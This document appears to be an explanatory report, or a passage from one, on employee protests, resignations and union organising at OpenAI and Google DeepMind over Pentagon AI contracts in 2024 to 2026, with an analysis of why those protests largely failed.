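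Some customers campaigned for people to leave ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that weekend that the deal "was definitely rushed". He defended it as an attempt to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry, and said elected governments should have more power than AI companies.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, then resigned. She did not object to national security work itself. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

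Altman later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Among disputes from 2024 on, this is the one in which protest most plausibly changed a contract's terms. Employees can claim some credit, since Kahn thought Altman aimed part of his public defense at them. But the boycott and the outside criticism came at the same time, and it is hard to say which of the three mattered most. OpenAI did not meet the employees' actual demand, which was to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

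### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought another ordinary petition would fail. He believed Google could withstand losing 100 engineers but not a few stars, so he focused on Dean. He organized a petition, signed by about 250 employees, that asked Dean to do all he could to stop any deal that crossed the two limits. Turner also encouraged Dean to sign the brief supporting Anthropic.

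The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests, and that its employees' signatures on the brief added to their concern that it might back out again. This temporarily hurt Google, which wanted the Pentagon's business.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal. It would have barred Google from supplying AI for systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control, or for turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. It would have allowed work on missile defense and logistics. A seven-member review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which management had overruled it. In April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says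 he never received their assessment.

In late April, when news of a likely deal leaked, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work altogether. Google signed the contract anyway. The terms are more permissive than the published parts of OpenAI's deal:

- The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".
- Both sides agree that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.
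- Google cannot veto lawful uses.
- Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock saw no such duty in the portion of OpenAI's contract that was public.

Google's management responded in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military, but did not explicitly acknowledge the new contract. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, and that some had not heard of the letter either. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, after the contract was in place.

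Google had withdrawn that February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Bloomberg News reported, although the official reason was a lack of resources. So Google still had a way to stop weapons work, but management controlled it. It also worked only when Google knew what the customer wanted to build, and "any lawful purpose" terms don't require the Pentagon to disclose that.

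Turner resigned over the April contract, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android operating system. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped working the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October over Google's US and Israeli military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

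Liguori also published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses, including in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. This is one of the few concrete concessions any Google employee obtained in these years, but it does not change the military contracts.

### The DeepMind union effort

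The union effort became formal in May 2026, when CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition. Recognition would require Google to bargain with the union on behalf of staff. Only people who had already joined the union voted, though some headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionize. Google told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize".

On May 5 the CWU and Unite wrote to Google requesting union recognition for at least 1,000 people tied to the London office and gave it ten working days to respond, according to Computer Weekly. The CWU said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse particular projects on moral grounds (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter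 Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

Google refused union recognition two weeks later but offered to meet through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If talks fail, unions can still ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition under British law, which legislation had made easier a month earlier (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

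The talks did fail. On November 12 the two unions applied to the committee, according to WIRED's report as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff on both sides of the question. (Earlier that month Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new right of access, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.)

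Reports differ on whether a ballot is certain. On December 1, Steinhorn wrote of an "upcoming union election" covering 1,200 people. WIRED put the number at roughly 1,000 and reported that the committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support to trigger a ballot. Staff expected the vote in the coming months. A ballot seems likely but has no date.

If the unions win, the law will require Google to respect the result, but that may not give employees a say over military contracts. Google describes the recognition request as covering pay, hours and holiday, and DeepMind's management now argues that staff are not entitled to bargain over which contracts the company takes. The organizers still intend to demand that Google withdraw from its US and Israeli military contracts.

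## Why did protest not keep the earlier commitments in place?

Protest got Google out of Project Maven in 2018, so an explanation has to account for what was different by 2026 and fit the timing of the companies' decisions. OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their limits between January 2024 and February 2025, about a year or more before the Pentagon publicly threatened to punish a company for keeping any limits. Several plausible explanations describe conditions that already existed in 2018, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

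### Layoffs

Tech workers lost bargaining power when their employers began laying people off. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023 and has probably cut another 1,500 to 3,000 engineers in 2026, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). Some of those laid off also lost the visa sponsorship that let them stay in the United States. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, said in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) that tech workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago, partly because AI companies promise to automate programming.

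The researchers who build the models are in a much stronger position. Lovely calls them irreplaceable for now and describes pay packages worth a billion dollars. Protest did not work best at DeepMind, though it should have if scarcity were enough. Probably only a few people there are hard to replace. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

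Layoffs don't seem to have made Google's staff afraid to sign petitions. In July 2026, 4,500 of them petitioned Pichai for guaranteed severance and other protections, more than four times as many as signed that spring's letter against classified work. Job insecurity may have changed what employees protested about more than it discouraged them from protesting. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that the union wanted to settle job security first, after which "we can start making more powerful demands".

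### Punishment and closed channels

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that Google learned from that dispute to crack down on internal communication. The company shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, which she said made it harder for employees to organize. That fits the DeepMind researcher's account of colleagues who had never heard of the 2026 contract or the letter against it.

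Other companies besides Google also punished protesters. Hossam Nasr told Lazare, in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, that Microsoft fired him the day after he organized a vigil on its campus for victims of the war in Gaza. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, banned discussion of the Middle East conflict in company-wide forums in March 2025 and then fired an employee who challenged the ban, according to a former colleague. Google told the BBC that it has strict policies against retaliation and dedicated channels for raising concerns.

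Fear explains less at OpenAI, where employees criticized the February 2026 deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he didn't think the deal was worth it, and later that he was proud to work where people could speak their minds (Gold, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). Jasmine Wang, who works on safety there, asked for independent lawyers to analyze the deal's amended wording. This open criticism may have helped bring about the amendment, but OpenAI kept the contract.

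A company that punishes employees for protesting may still change course later, as Microsoft did. In September 2025, nearly a year after firing Nasr, it cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Journalists had revealed that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The exposure of this specific use probably influenced the decision more than the protests did, though the organizers had been campaigning on the issue well before the journalists' reports.

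### Promises that a company could change alone

OpenAI and Google could withdraw their promises without asking anyone, and staff had no formal chance to object beforehand. Employees therefore had to persuade management to reverse a decision, which is harder than persuading it not to make one. The timing was better for the Maven protesters because Google's contract was due to expire in March 2019, so the company could meet much of their demand by not renewing it.

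Lovely goes too far in arguing that people should regard promises with nothing to back them up as marketing, because companies sometimes keep such promises. Google could have changed its 2018 list of excluded applications at any time, yet left it in place for more than six years. Anthropic kept its two limits in 2026 even though doing so hurt the company considerably and no outsider could have forced it to keep them.

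Even when Google's staff had advance notice of the classified contract and objected before the company signed it, the company signed anyway. Companies could drop their promises so easily because they controlled them, but that does not explain why they wanted to.

### Rivals ready to take the work

A company that refuses a contract loses the money, and the military gets its AI from someone else. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms similar to Google's. Nolan points out that this gave Google's management an argument it had lacked during Maven.

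But the Pentagon had other willing suppliers in 2018 too, and Google still left Maven. After Google announced that it would leave, more than a dozen large defense firms approached Pentagon officials, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*.

The more important difference may be what employees wanted. The Maven signers wanted Google out of "the business of war", and they could get that even if Palantir took over the work. The 2026 protesters wanted to prevent mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and one company's refusal does little to prevent either if a rival agrees to do the work.

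Workers understood this problem, so they asked companies to refuse together. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft made an appeal similar to the joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

The plan had some chance of working, because the Pentagon would have struggled to replace Anthropic if OpenAI and Google had both held out. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but its Grok model was not seen as a full substitute for Claude, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. However, each company stood to gain most by accepting while the others refused, and OpenAI signed the day after its staff's letter became public.

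### No single project to refuse

Maven was one contract with a purpose anyone could understand. The 2025 contracts ranged from logistics to "warfighting" across the armed forces, and the prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks, according to The Intercept. An engineer who makes Gemini better at writing code may be helping a hospital, a payroll office and a targeting team, with no way to tell. Shaad Hussain took a job at Cisco because his product served hospitals and universities, he told Lazare. He later learned that Cisco supplied Israel's military, but not whether his own product was involved. Management may not know how its products are used either. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could not weigh in on individual military operations, Gold reports.

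Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review is good evidence for this explanation. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google pulled out on February 11, 2026, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, although the proposal was among the successful ones. The reviewers could judge a drone swarm because someone had described it to them, and the classified contract does not require such a description.

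It is less clear that employees caused the withdrawal. Google withdrew two weeks before the joint letter, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Memories of Maven may have influenced the reviewers, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The withdrawal probably did not stop the technology. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also advanced past the first round. Even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, during its own dispute over autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). (That need not have broken its limit on weapons without human control, since a person would be giving the swarm its orders.)

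Protest could fail even when employees had a visible project to oppose. OpenAI's work with Anduril had a clear purpose, and it went ahead despite objections. In April 2026, Google's employees had no single project to oppose, so they opposed all classified work. They argued in a letter that nothing less could guarantee that Google would avoid association with harmful uses, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. This gave them a contract to oppose, but it also meant opposing uses that many of their colleagues probably accepted.

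### Employees who accepted defense work

The best survey evidence comes from the years just after Maven. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals at US companies how they felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. CSET found that 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative, including only 7% who were extremely negative.

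Engineers' comfort with military AI depended heavily on its use. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which drew 1,178 responses from software engineers. They were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, including the use of force to intercept unmanned weapons. OpenAI and Anduril planned something close to such interception, which may help explain why some OpenAI staff defended the deal. But 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

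Both surveys had response rates of little more than 1%, so the people who answered may not be typical. They also predate ChatGPT and all the contracts at issue. But more recent evidence from OpenAI is consistent with their findings. An employee told Gold that many colleagues saw a need to support the government in its competition with China but thought the company had rushed the contract.

People who object to a company's conduct may not act on their objections. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues. Those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled them often said that they needed the money or that unethical workplaces were unavoidable. One respondent said they would take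 an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The sample is small, and students looking for a first job have less choice than senior researchers.

Mixed opinions help explain why staff never united against military work in general, but not why protest failed from February to April 2026, when many protesters asked only for the two limits. One of those limits covered almost exactly the use that made most of RAND's respondents uncomfortable.

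### Did too few people protest?

Far fewer of Google's staff signed in 2026 than in 2018, both in number and as a share of the company.

| Letter or petition | Signers | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | About 4,000, later nearly 5,000 | About 100,000 | 4%, later 5% |
| Google, joint letter on the two limits, 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.5% |
| Google, letter against classified work, 2026 | Over 600, later about 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.3%, later 0.5% |
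| OpenAI, joint letter on the two limits, 2026 | Over 100 | At most about 10,000 | At least 1% |
| Google, job security petition, 2026 | 4,500 | 190,000 | 2.4% |

The 2026 figure for Google's workforce comes from a March filing cited by KQED, and the final counts for the joint letter come from Lovely. The 2018 shares are slightly too low because they use a workforce figure from a year later, when the company was larger. The figure for OpenAI's workforce is a rough upper estimate, based on Axios's combined total of around 200,000 for the two companies, of which Google accounts for at least 190,000. So OpenAI's true share was probably well above 1%.

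Google's protesters would have needed about 9,500 signatures in 2026 to match the share of employees who signed the Maven letter. The shares are also consistent with the companies' different responses. OpenAI had the higher share and was the only one to amend its deal, although a customer boycott also put pressure on it to do so.

Still, the share of employees who sign a letter can be a poor guide to its effect. About 5% of DeepMind signed the May 2024 letter, the same proportion as signed the Maven letter across Google, and they got no meaningful response. The April 2026 letter also failed, even though seniority may matter more than numbers and its open signers included 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK. Low turnout probably made the protests easier to ignore, but a few thousand more signatures probably would not have been enough by then, given what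 Google risked by refusing defense work.

### Punishment by the government

Anthropic's treatment showed other companies that refusing the Pentagon could lose them more than a contract. The contract was worth at most $200 million, which a large company could afford to lose. But Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from commercial activity with Anthropic, Bloomberg reported, which threatened the company's ordinary business. Google sells cloud services to many companies that also do defense work. Nolan notes that its management could now argue that refusing the Pentagon's terms carried serious legal and business risks. Employees could not threaten losses on that scale with a petition.

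Government threats explain Google's decision in April 2026 better than anything else does, but they explain the earlier changes poorly. When OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024 and Meta opened Llama to US agencies that November, the government was not publicly threatening either company. Both expected to gain from defense work, or at least from good relations with the government.

The threat was also less severe than it first seemed. In May, Lovely wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model had made the government more dependent on the company than ever, and that both sides reportedly wanted to end the dispute. A California court ruled against one of the two designations in August, but Google had already signed by then.

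### The Pentagon's wariness of Google

Starting with Maven, employees had more influence on the Pentagon's view of Google than on Google's own decisions. Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) reported that a senior defense official called Google's AI research its "key differentiator" in the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. Google's staff were objecting to the same research that made the company attractive to the military, and the article described the internal argument over it as "baggage".

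Eight years after Google backed out of Pentagon work, some Pentagon officials still feared that it would do so again. Other companies also face pressure to avoid defense work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) concludes that at least some AI firms will cite the ethical concerns of employees or investors as a reason not to compete for it.

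This influence was real, but it delayed Google's deal at most. It may even have worked against the protesters. A customer worried that a supplier will back out has good reason to demand terms that give the supplier no veto, and Google had good reason to accept them because it wanted to look dependable. No published account of the negotiations confirms this, but the contract's terms are consistent with it.

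### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Many people think employees should have lost this argument, because voters elect the government but not a technology company's executives or engineers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Defense officials told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance. They mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI. They also worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied it would do.

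One reply is that "lawful" is a weak standard when the law is out of date. Congress wrote the main US surveillance statute in 1978, decades before AI could turn legally purchased data into profiles of Americans. This issue came up in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo quoted by Lovely, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept the company's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The offer suggests that the phrase mattered to the Pentagon, though it may only have objected to a supplier limiting lawful intelligence work.

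Another reply is that suppliers may set terms for what they sell, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. This is convincing for limits that both sides agree to in advance. It is weaker if the supplier expects to interpret those limits during a military operation, or if every capable supplier imposes the same limits, leaving the government no alternative. The joint letter's signers hoped all these suppliers would impose the same limits, so the democratic objection applies more strongly to their plan than to Anthropic acting alone.

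Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,541 registered voters. A plurality supported AI companies' freedom to set limits on military use, and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

Neither reply gives employees a right to decide what the military does with AI. Employees have a better claim to decide what they themselves work on, and DeepMind's union organizers have asked for a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Mazo suggested broader remedies to Bansal: laws against military uses of AI, and company board seats for elected worker representatives, who could object before management signed a contract.
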